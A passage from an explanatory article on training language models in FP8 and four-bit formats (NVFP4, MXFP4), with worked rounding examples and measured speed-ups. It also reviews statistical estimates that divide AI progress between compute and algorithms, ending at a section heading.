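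Developers who publish their methods usually seem to use FP8 for the largest multiplications in such models. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a block-scaled form of FP8, MXFP8, for the experts and converts activations before sending them to the experts, which halves the traffic between chips. Nvidia pretrained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in the four-bit format NVFP4, though Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues say in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) that four-bit training still has no definitive recipe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely say what their largest runs use.

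Training in the shorter formats still uses the older remedies. To save bandwidth, *DeepSeek-V4* rounds the experts' gradients to BF16 before sending them between chips, and it rounds them stochastically, as Gupta and colleagues did in 2015. Each chip then uses FP32 to add up the gradients it receives.

### Hardware or algorithm?

An FP8 operation usually counts the same as an FP32 one in measures of training compute. If a developer switches from BF16 to FP8 and does 1.5 times as many operations in the same time, training compute rises by half, but the compute-equivalent gain stays at 1, however much research the switch required. Kalamkar and colleagues follow this convention in listing low precision alongside specialised circuits as a source of compute growth.

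The delay in adopting FP8 is a good reason to give numerical methods some of the credit. The H100 had FP8 tensor cores in 2022, and Nvidia's software supported FP8 training well before DeepSeek-V3. Yet *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says that no open large model was trained in FP8 before V3 appeared at the end of 2024. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that if earlier schemes had been stable enough to save money, DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own low-level code. Closed developers may have trained in FP8 earlier without disclosing it, in which case the delay was shorter than it looks.

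Reduced-precision training methods save very little time without circuits that compute in the smaller formats. Micikevicius and colleagues had an accurate FP8 training recipe in 2022, but they simulated FP8 using 16-bit arithmetic, so their runs cannot have been any faster than 16-bit ones. Epoch AI likewise describes the gains from new formats as "contingent on hardware support".

The comparison between chips and algorithms depends on which of them is credited with the gain from shorter numbers. From the K20X in FP32 to the H100 in dense FP8, peak throughput per chip rose about 500-fold in ten years, and a factor of four of that increase came from shorter numbers. Hernandez and Brown's rate of algorithmic progress gives a 180-fold gain over the same length of time. The table uses logarithms to calculate each side's share of the combined gain, both with the factor of four credited to chips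 and with it credited to algorithms.

| Who gets the credit for shorter numbers | Gain per chip | Gain from algorithms | Chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (the usual accounting) | 500 | 180 | 54% |
| Half each | 250 | 360 | 48% |
| Algorithms | 125 | 720 | 42% |

So changing how the gains are counted is enough to change which of the two comes out ahead. The middle row seems the fairest, because neither the circuits nor the methods add much speed without the other. All three rows are rough, because they use peak speeds, assume that the H100 trains in FP8, and extrapolate from a rate measured on image networks up to 2019. For a run in BF16, the disputed factor is only two, and the chips' share would fall from 52 to 45 per cent.

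Whether shorter numbers count as compute or as algorithmic progress matters much less once spending is included. By Dally's estimate, training compute grew 10 million times in 12 years, or about 23 doublings, and shorter numbers account for at most two of them. At Hernandez and Brown's rate, algorithms add nine doublings over the same period. Counting those two as algorithmic progress would lower compute's share of the total from 72 to 66 per cent.

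The line between algorithms and hardware is also hard to draw consistently, because the same step can move from software into a circuit. On the H800, DeepSeek's own code applied the scale factors for each tile. Blackwell's tensor cores apply scale factors to small blocks in hardware, and *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* reports that this matches BF16 with careful rounding, using E4M3 for every tensor as DeepSeek did. Classifying the step by where it runs would make it an algorithm on the H800 and hardware on Blackwell. Nvidia had announced the feature before DeepSeek published its scheme, so neither simply copied the other.

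One way around the problem is to estimate the effect of precision separately. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe training a two-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards for less than $6,900, and estimate how much they saved through each of four choices: the card, FP8, the training method and the ordering of the data. They warn against multiplying the savings together, since each has its own baseline, and note that FP8 saved money only because the cards had Blackwell's FP8 circuits.

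## Four-bit training and the lower limit on precision

Four bits allow sixteen patterns. In E2M1, the layout of current four-bit floating-point numbers, two of the patterns mean zero, so a number can take only fifteen values:

0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6.

The largest value in the four-bit E2M1 format is only twelve times the smallest positive one, and a layer's weights or gradients usually span a much wider range. Four-bit formats therefore give each block of values its own scale factor, as DeepSeek's FP8 training did with tiles of 128 values, but they use smaller blocks.

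### Two ways to scale a block

MXFP4, an industry standard from 2023, gives each block of 32 values a shared 8-bit scale factor, which must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, and its shared factor is an E4M3 number, which can fall between powers of two. E4M3 covers a much narrower range than MXFP4's factor, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 factor for the whole tensor. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5, according to *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a post on Nvidia's research blog.

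To convert a block, a program divides the block's largest magnitude by 6, rounds the result to a scale factor that the format can store, divides every value by that factor, and rounds each result to the nearest E2M1 value. For example, the ideal scale for a block of four numbers (3.3, 2.2, −1.2 and 0.4) is 3.3 ÷ 6 = 0.55.

The nearest scales available in MXFP4 are 0.5 and 1. Nvidia rounds up to 1 because rounding down would push the largest value past 6 and clip it.

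For NVFP4, suppose the largest value anywhere in the tensor is 84. The tensor-wide factor is then 6 × 448 ÷ 84 = 32, which makes the largest block scale equal to E4M3's maximum of 448. This block's scale becomes 0.55 × 32 = 17.6, which rounds to 18 in E4M3, so the effective scale is 18 ÷ 32 = 0.5625.

| Original | MXFP4 (scale 1) | Error | NVFP4 (scale 0.5625) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.30 | 6 × 0.5625 = 3.375 | 0.075 |
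| 2.2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.20 | 4 × 0.5625 = 2.25 | 0.05 |
| −1.2 | −1 × 1 = −1 | 0.20 | −2 × 0.5625 = −1.125 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.5625 = 0.281 | 0.119 |
| Average | | 0.20 | | 0.08 |

NVFP4 has a slightly larger error on the smallest number, but its average error is 2.5 times lower. The example is close to the worst case for MXFP4, because a scale of 1 leaves the values 4 and 6 unused. If the block's largest number had been 6, both formats would have used a scale of 1 and given identical results. NVFP4's smaller blocks also help, because an outlier worsens the scale for 15 neighbours instead of 31.

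### Nvidia's training recipe

A better format alone is not enough for four-bit training. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that models diverged early when every linear layer used NVFP4 with no other changes. Its recipe computes the forward product and both backward products (the activation gradient and the weight gradient) in NVFP4 for most linear layers, and adds four measures to prevent divergence.

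About 15 per cent of the linear layers stay in BF16, most of them near the end of the network, where rounding damages the weight gradients most. In a test model with 1.2 billion parameters, keeping the last four blocks of layers in BF16 was enough to stabilise training, but keeping the first four was not. Attention, the embedding table and the output layer also stay in higher-precision formats, and the master weights stay in FP32.

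Nvidia rounds gradients stochastically but rounds weights and activations to the nearest value. The test model diverged when Nvidia used stochastic rounding on weights or activations, possibly because it makes each rounded value less accurate.

The third remedy, a Hadamard transform, reduces the damage from outliers by replacing a group of numbers with sums and differences. For two numbers,

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

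If the other input to the multiplication goes through the same transform, the sum of products does not change:

[(a + b)(c + d) + (a − b)(c − d)]/2 = ac + bd.

Nvidia's version of the Hadamard transform works on groups of 16 values. A single value of 16 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4, so the block can use a scale four times finer. The transform first flips the signs of some inputs according to a fixed random pattern, so that outliers are unlikely to add up to another large value. Nvidia applies it only to the weight-gradient product, because using it on the other two matrix products in training made the test model worse.

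The last remedy is two-dimensional scaling of the weights. A tensor core requires blocks to run along the dimension it sums over, and that dimension changes between the forward and backward passes. With ordinary blocks, the same weight can round to one value in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. The gradient is then computed for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Nvidia avoids this by using a single scale for each 16 × 16 square of weights.

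Nvidia tested the recipe on a model with 12 billion parameters, a mix of Mamba and attention layers, which it trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1 per cent of the FP8 loss until the last fifth of training and finished slightly more than 1.5 per cent above it. Benchmark scores were close:

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.36 | 76.57 |
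| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics (average) | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual (average) | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Common sense (average) | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Code (average) | 59.52 | 56.67 |

Closing a loss gap of 1.5 per cent would take about 35 per cent more compute if loss falls as roughly the 0.05 power of compute, as Kaplan and colleagues found. That would use up a good part of FP4's advantage on Blackwell, where peak throughput in FP4 is only two to three times the peak in FP8. But when Nvidia moved just the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18 per cent of training, the gap shrank to 0.5 per cent, and only about 6 per cent of the run's arithmetic had to use the longer format.

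Nvidia also compared the two four-bit formats, using the same recipe on a model with 8 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5 per cent higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens, or 36 per cent more, to match NVFP4's loss.

### Which remedies matter

Agrusa and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, examined the recipe's components in 2026. They trained a standard model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, each on up to a trillion tokens. The BF16 layers were essential. Even with an improved recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer ran in NVFP4.

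The best recipe worked without two-dimensional scaling. It went back to one-dimensional blocks for the weights and used larger Hadamard transforms on both backward products. For gradients, it replaced stochastic rounding with another unbiased method that makes smaller errors. For many blocks, it also chose the better-fitting of two possible scales. The final loss was less than 1.2 per cent above BF16 for the smaller model and less than 0.81 per cent above it for the larger one. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with the 2025 recipe.

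Agrusa and colleagues also ran the 2025 recipe three times on each model to see how much the results vary by chance. The final loss varied by less than 0.1 per cent, but average code scores varied by about 6 per cent and MMLU-Pro scores by 6 to 10 per cent. The 5 per cent drop in code scores in Nvidia's original comparison could therefore be due to chance. But benchmarks this noisy are poor evidence that four-bit training does no harm, since they could easily miss a small drop in quality that shows up in the loss.

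Short experiments can also give misleading results. The ranking of the recipes did not stabilize until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

### Four bits on AMD's chips

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on AMD's MI355X, a chip that multiplies MXFP4 numbers directly. They measured how many more tokens the model needed to reach a fixed validation target in MXFP4 than in FP8.

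| Products in MXFP4 | Remedy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | None | 8–9% |
| Forward and activation gradient | None | 10–11% |
| All three | None | 26–27% |
| All three | Hadamard transform without random signs | 8–9% |
| All three | Hadamard transform with random signs | Never reached the target |
| All three | Stochastic rounding | Never reached the target |

The weight gradient is the weak point, which fits Nvidia's decision to apply the Hadamard transform there. The two failures are harder to reconcile with Nvidia's recipe, which relies on both random signs and stochastic rounding. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because Nvidia's MXFP4 run used both and converged. One difference is that Cim and colleagues tried each remedy alone, and Nvidia also found that stochastic rounding by itself only delayed divergence. But Cim and colleagues' model converged with no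 remedy at all, so something in their set-up made the added randomness harmful. They warn that a recipe that works for one model may not suit another.

Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, trained the 20-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts design of OpenAI's gpt-oss from scratch, using random Hadamard transforms and stochastic rounding. It took 20 per cent more steps to reach its target than in BF16. Training in NVFP4 also took 20 per cent more, so that format's finer scales gave no visible advantage here.

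Wang and colleagues attributed part of the delay to oscillating weights. If a master weight lies almost halfway between two E2M1 values, tiny corrections can make its rounded copy jump back and forth while the master weight hardly moves. Their program compares the total distance each master weight and its rounded copy move over 200 steps. If the copy has moved more than four times as far, the program sets the master weight to the rounded value. This cut the extra steps from 20 to 5 per cent.

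This result is weak evidence about long runs. The program measured validation loss only every 768 steps, so it could not have detected a delay smaller than 5 per cent. The run covered only about 2 billion tokens, far short of the 150 billion at which Agrusa and colleagues found that rankings began to settle. Because the group simulated MXFP4 on an older chip, it could not measure any gain in speed.

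### Measured speed against peak speed

Nvidia's GB200 multiplies FP4 numbers four times as fast as BF16 numbers, and the GB300 six times as fast. Whole training runs speed up much less:

| Measurement | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters | FP8 | 1.9 |
| Cim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | FP8 | 1.2 |
| The same, after counting the extra tokens | FP8 | 1.09 to 1.10 |
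| Hu, Llama-type model with 8 billion parameters, Nvidia's software | BF16 | 1.47 |
| The same model, Hu's fastest software | BF16 | 2.01 |

One reason is that only the large matrix products get faster. If they take 80 per cent of a training step in BF16 and then run four times as fast, the step takes 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of its original time, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

Converting numbers to four bits also takes time, as Hu (2026) describes in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*. The chip has to find each block's largest value, pack the results, and often arrange them in two layouts, one for each direction of use. If it writes intermediate results to main memory between these steps, the extra traffic can cancel the speed gained from four-bit arithmetic. NVFP4 adds a further delay because the chip must find the largest value in the whole tensor before it can set any block's final scale.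 Hu's software does the conversion inside the operations that produce the numbers. Even so, its fastest version reached the equivalent of only 22 per cent of the GB200's peak FP4 throughput.

Conversion should slow large models proportionally less, because each matrix entry takes part in more multiplications as the matrices get wider, while the work of converting it stays the same. This may be why Nvidia's figure for the 405-billion-parameter model is so much higher, though Nvidia also has an interest in reporting high figures because it sells the chips.

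The next table shows four of Hu's runs, each on 160 billion tokens. To weigh speed against quality, the last column divides the speed-up by the extra compute needed to close the loss gap, again estimated with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent.

| Training method | Speed-up over BF16 | Loss above BF16 | Speed-up after allowing for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 with Nvidia's software, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.21 |
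| NVFP4 with Nvidia's software in every block | 1.47 | 1.34% | 1.13 |
| MXFP4 with Hu's software and a Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.30 |
| MXFP4 with Hu's software, no Hadamard transform | 2.01 | 6.53% | 0.57 |

The fastest method is worse than BF16 once its higher loss is taken into account. The other three are ahead, but by far less than a factor of four, and it is uncertain how much extra compute would offset a given increase in loss. Nvidia needed 36 per cent more tokens to make up about one percentage point of loss. At that rate, none of the four methods would be more than about 10 per cent ahead of BF16.

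The figures are also rough because Hu ran each method once and used different batch arrangements for the two sets of software. On a separate validation text, the MXFP4 run with the Hadamard transform did 0.3 per cent better than BF16.

### Models pretrained in four bits

Nvidia has released the clearest examples of models pretrained in four-bit precision. *Nemotron 3 Super* has 120 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has 550 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Both keep the last 15 per cent of the network and the attention layers in higher-precision formats.

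To compare NVFP4 with BF16, Nvidia took copies of Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training each for 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the NVFP4 loss was less than 0.4 per cent higher than the copies' loss, a smaller gap than in Nvidia's smaller models. Nvidia did not train a second Ultra entirely in BF16, and the copies inherited weights that had developed under NVFP4, so the comparison cannot show exactly what loss a full BF16 run would have reached.

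Ultra's training diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a change separate from the four-bit arithmetic. To reduce communication, engineers had begun adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, which lost small contributions. Going back to FP32 fixed the problem. The second failure came at about 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found the cause. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, which suggests that the four-bit arithmetic was not to blame, or that the damage was already in the weights. Nvidia went back to an earlier copy of the model, began lowering the learning rate (the size of the corrections) sooner, and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

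Super trained without such failures, but by the end of training the weight gradients for 7 per cent of its parameters were exactly zero. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, and the number returned to normal after a switch to BF16.

OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 also have four-bit weights in their experts. Huang and colleagues call the method quantisation-aware training, which rounds numbers during training so that the network learns to tolerate the rounding. Four-bit weights make a model smaller and cheaper to run, but reducing the precision of the weights alone does not speed up training, because GPUs need both inputs to a multiplication in the same format (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Precision*).

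### A formula for the best precision

Kumar and colleagues asked how many bits a developer with a fixed budget should use. They trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters. Their formula treats rounding as a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters that trains at P bits behaves as if it had only

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³,

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube reflects the separate damage from rounding the weights, the activations and the numbers in attention. The predicted loss after D training tokens is

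L = A/N_eff^α + B/D^β + E,

where A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The cost is 6 × N × D × P/16, so halving the bits pays for twice as many parameters.

The table shows the trade-off for γ = 4, a value that roughly reproduces the paper's main predictions.

| Bits | Share of parameters still effective | Effective parameters for the same cost (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
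| 8 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.52 |

Going from 16 bits to 8 reduces the effective parameter count by a third, but the compute saved allows twice as many parameters. Going from 8 bits to 4 reduces the effective count by more than the saved compute can make up for. Kumar and colleagues estimated that the best precision is 7 to 8 bits at any compute budget, and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger. If the model's size is fixed and only the training data grows, the best precision rises slowly with compute.

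Larger experiments at four bits have gone much better than this formula predicts. If only a quarter of the parameters were effective, a four-bit model should perform about as well as one a quarter of its size. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as roughly the 0.076 power of the number of parameters, so a fourfold reduction would raise the loss by about 11 per cent. In Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model, the loss rose by 1.5 per cent with NVFP4 and 2.5 per cent with MXFP4. The BF16 layers explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to models that used integer formats in the forward pass, without this recipe's remedies, and described their trends as suggestive rather than prescriptive.

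Later studies also suggest that the best precision depends on the rounding method. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula fits low-bit floating-point formats poorly. With the method in *QuEST* (2025), 4 bits performed better than any higher precision and slightly better than 3, which moves the optimum from 7 or 8 bits to about 4.

The floating-point study also found that at low precision, adding training data eventually makes a model worse. Nvidia's long runs have not shown this, although the gap between NVFP4 and FP8 widened late in the 12-billion-parameter run. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a simplified training process, finds that low precision need not impose a minimum error if the model's width and training time both keep growing. But the error can fall more slowly with compute, depending on where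 in the calculation the rounding happens.

### Below four bits

*QuEST* reports stable training even with one-bit weights and activations, so training doesn't seem to fail outright at any precision. The practical limit is the point where the quality lost by using shorter numbers outweighs the time saved. On the evidence so far, that point is about four bits, though a better rounding method could move it again.

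Ternary networks use fewer than four bits, but only for the weights. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The chip needs no multiplier to apply these weights, because it only has to add, subtract or skip each activation. Ternary weights would take up about a tenth of the memory of BF16 weights and about a third of the memory of NVFP4 weights. This helps speed up text generation, which is often limited by how fast the chip can read weights from memory.

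The benefit for training is much smaller, because current GPUs would still do the multiplications in a longer format. Even a chip designed for ternary weights would save little arithmetic compared with FP4. By the square rule, multiplying two E2M1 significands takes 4 one-bit products, against 64 for BF16. FP4 therefore already removes most of the multiplier, while the longer running sum and data movement remain.

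Designers halved the length of numbers three times to get from FP32 to FP4, and they can halve it only twice more before reaching one bit. If each halving again doubled peak throughput, the total gain would be fourfold. Scale factors would reduce the memory saving, because an 8-bit factor for every 16 values adds half a bit to each. Better use of existing four-bit circuits could bring a similar gain without further loss of precision, since Hu's runs were at most twice as fast as BF16 on a chip whose four-bit peak is four times its BF16 peak. Even a fourfold gain would equal only about a year of growth in training compute at the rate Epoch AI measured.

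## Statistical estimates of what compute and algorithms contributed

Most estimates of how much compute and algorithms each contributed are statistical, because few researchers have run the most direct experiment, which is to train old networks with modern amounts of compute and modern networks with old amounts. Instead, researchers collect published networks, record each one's performance, publication date and training compute, and fit an equation that separates the effect of compute from the effect of time. They count any improvement over time at a fixed amount of compute as algorithmic progress.

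### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to networks that classify ImageNet photographs, building on an existing collection of 124. In their equation, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. The compute part is

C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute).

A year of progress adds as much to C as a 2.8-fold increase in compute, because 0.154 × ln 2.8 ≈ 0.159. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to random resamples of their data, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months.

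Hernandez and Brown found a longer halving time, 16 months, partly because they chose an easy accuracy target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a network that must get 60 per cent of images right at the first guess, and 20 days for one that must get 88 per cent right. The 20-day figure overstates how fast methods improved. Early networks could hardly have reached 88 per cent with any amount of compute, so almost any later method looks enormously more efficient.

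### Shapley values

A halving time does not show how much of an improvement came from each source. To work that out, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The difficulty is that the answer depends on which change comes first. Here are two invented cases in which a network's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
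| Old methods, old compute | 60% | 60% |
| New methods, old compute | 70% | 60% |
| Old methods, new compute | 75% | 65% |
| New methods, new compute | 80% | 80% |

In case A, if the methods change first, they account for 10 points of the gain and compute accounts for the other 10. If compute changes first, it accounts for 15 points and the methods for 5. The Shapley value averages each contribution over both orders, so the methods get 7.5 points (37.5 per cent of the gain) and compute gets 12.5 (62.5 per cent).

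Case B gives the same shares, but here the new methods achieve nothing without the new compute, which itself achieves little without them. A Shapley value splits a gain fairly but doesn't show how much each factor depended on the other, which is what matters most to people who think hardware and algorithms are inseparable.

Researchers also rarely observe the two middle rows. Nobody trained a 2012 design with the budget of a 2022 network, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to fill in those cells with their equation's predictions. Some of their results:

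| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a large Transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms and compute mattered about equally overall, with algorithms more important in the early years and compute in the later ones.

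### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the method to text. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Their equation adds time to a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

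L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, though the preferred version of the equation leaves it out. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The two exponential factors extend an ordinary scaling law so that each year lowers the loss as if the model had more parameters and more data.

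Effective data doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. If β and b are both 0.04, that is 0.69 years, or about eight months. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Using a Shapley analysis, they attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the gains to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

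The conference version of the paper gives these shares for some pairs of models:

| Improvement | Larger model and dataset | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 69% | 32% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 76% | 24% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

The estimated share for algorithms is small in the last row partly because the row covers only two years. If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, two years give only an eightfold gain, and OpenAI was scaling up its models very quickly over the same period.

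The equation also attributes to compute some gains that an algorithm may have made possible. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone saved as much compute as nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. They note that this estimate may be too low, because the Transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively. The equation counts the gains from that extra compute as scaling.

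### How both sides can cite the same paper

Algorithms improved faster than chips, but total training compute grew faster than either, because developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer. The paper can therefore estimate that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, three times as fast as the two-year doubling of Moore's law, and still attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains to compute.

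Ho and colleagues roughly extrapolate that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 58 per cent of that increase and algorithms 42 per cent.

The 58 per cent includes the effects of faster chips, more chips and longer training. Based on Dally's estimate of the growth in training compute over 12 years, throughput per chip accounted for about 39 per cent of that growth. If the same share applies here, faster chips would have contributed about 23 per cent of the growth in effective compute, more chips and longer training 35 per cent, and algorithms the largest share.

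This ranking is uncertain because small differences in the halving time compound over nine years. A halving time of 14.3 months would make the algorithmic gain only about 190-fold, while one of 4.5 months would make it 17 million-fold, more than the growth in compute. The conference version's preferred equation gives 6.1 months, and its abstract gives a wider interval of 2 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the shortest halving times.

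They also never observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between real models. When they compared models that had reached the same score in different years, they found longer halving times of about 12 and 17 months.

Later publications often repeat both findings. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 2 to 6 times a year, so either could be growing faster.

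### 809 models up to March 2025

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, wanted to know whether leading companies have private methods that others lack. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on the MMLU-Pro exam. Their regression equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε,

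where y is a model's score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that score, which avoids the problem that scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. The term δ depends on the release period and measures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer, and ε is whatever is peculiar to the individual model.

They estimated β_c at 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, δ rose by 0.69. Dividing this rise by β_c converts it into a compute factor of 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5, so a model from the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match one from the last.

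In the same data, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The table breaks down that improvement and the change in the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
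| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²³·⁹ to 10²⁷·⁶ | 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ |
| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

For the best models, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. For the small models, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, and shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to offsetting the drop. With smaller developers included, compute fell nearly 8,000-fold.

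Mertens and colleagues summarise compute's share of performance at the frontier as 80 to 90 per cent. They estimate the share at 77 per cent for Llama 2 and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. A share of a score, unlike a share of an improvement, depends on the baseline. The published coefficients imply a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly a million times less compute than Llama 2 used. A higher baseline would reduce compute's share.

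The 7.5-fold figure also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on smaller groups, and their conversion formula gives very different gains for each:

| Sample | Log-odds from ten times more compute | Shared algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| 122 models from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| The 61 of those with the most compute | 0.47 | 51-fold |

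In the last group, which is the closest to the frontier, compute matters less and shared progress matters more. With this group's coefficient, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points of improvement, rather than all of them. Estimates from 61 models are imprecise, so the table is better evidence that the gain is uncertain than that it was 51-fold.

The sample also ends in March 2025, before most of the progress with reasoning models. It excludes those models because Mertens and colleagues could not measure the compute they use while answering. When the researchers added ten of them back, scaling remained the most important factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin.

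### Laboratories that differ from each other

These equations assume that everyone working in the same year has equally good methods, except that Mertens and colleagues' regression includes developer terms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the results. A laboratory learns from small experiments how good its methods are, then decides how much compute or data to use. If laboratories with better methods also scale up more, the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress.

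The bias can also go the other way. A company with much better methods may lead the market with a modest training run, while a weaker rival needs an enormous one to compete. Estimates then understate the benefit of scale and overstate the speed of algorithmic progress.

Whitfill simulated models to measure the size of the effect, using the real dataset sizes and publication dates from Ho and colleagues' study. True progress in the simulation was 45 per cent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 per cent when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of a laboratory's methods was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on an assumption about how much laboratories differ, which nobody has measured.

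One piece of evidence suggests the estimated rates of progress are too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' data gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is b/β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would reduce it about ninefold and lengthen the halving time from eight months to more than six years.

That correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation omits E, the irreducible part of the loss, so it is fitted to the total loss, which changes by a smaller percentage than the reducible part. This shrinks β and b in about the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes. Combining b from an equation without E with β from one with E therefore exaggerates the difference. Whitfill presents the factor of nine only as a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

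Even if all laboratories were alike, the effects of time and compute would be hard to separate, because both increased together. If every model had used exactly five times as much compute as the models of the year before, no regression could separate them. The estimates depend on models that depart from the trend, such as small models released late. Whitfill recommends experiments, including natural ones, though distillation spoiled the obvious candidate, the US chip controls.

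### Guessed compute and missing training

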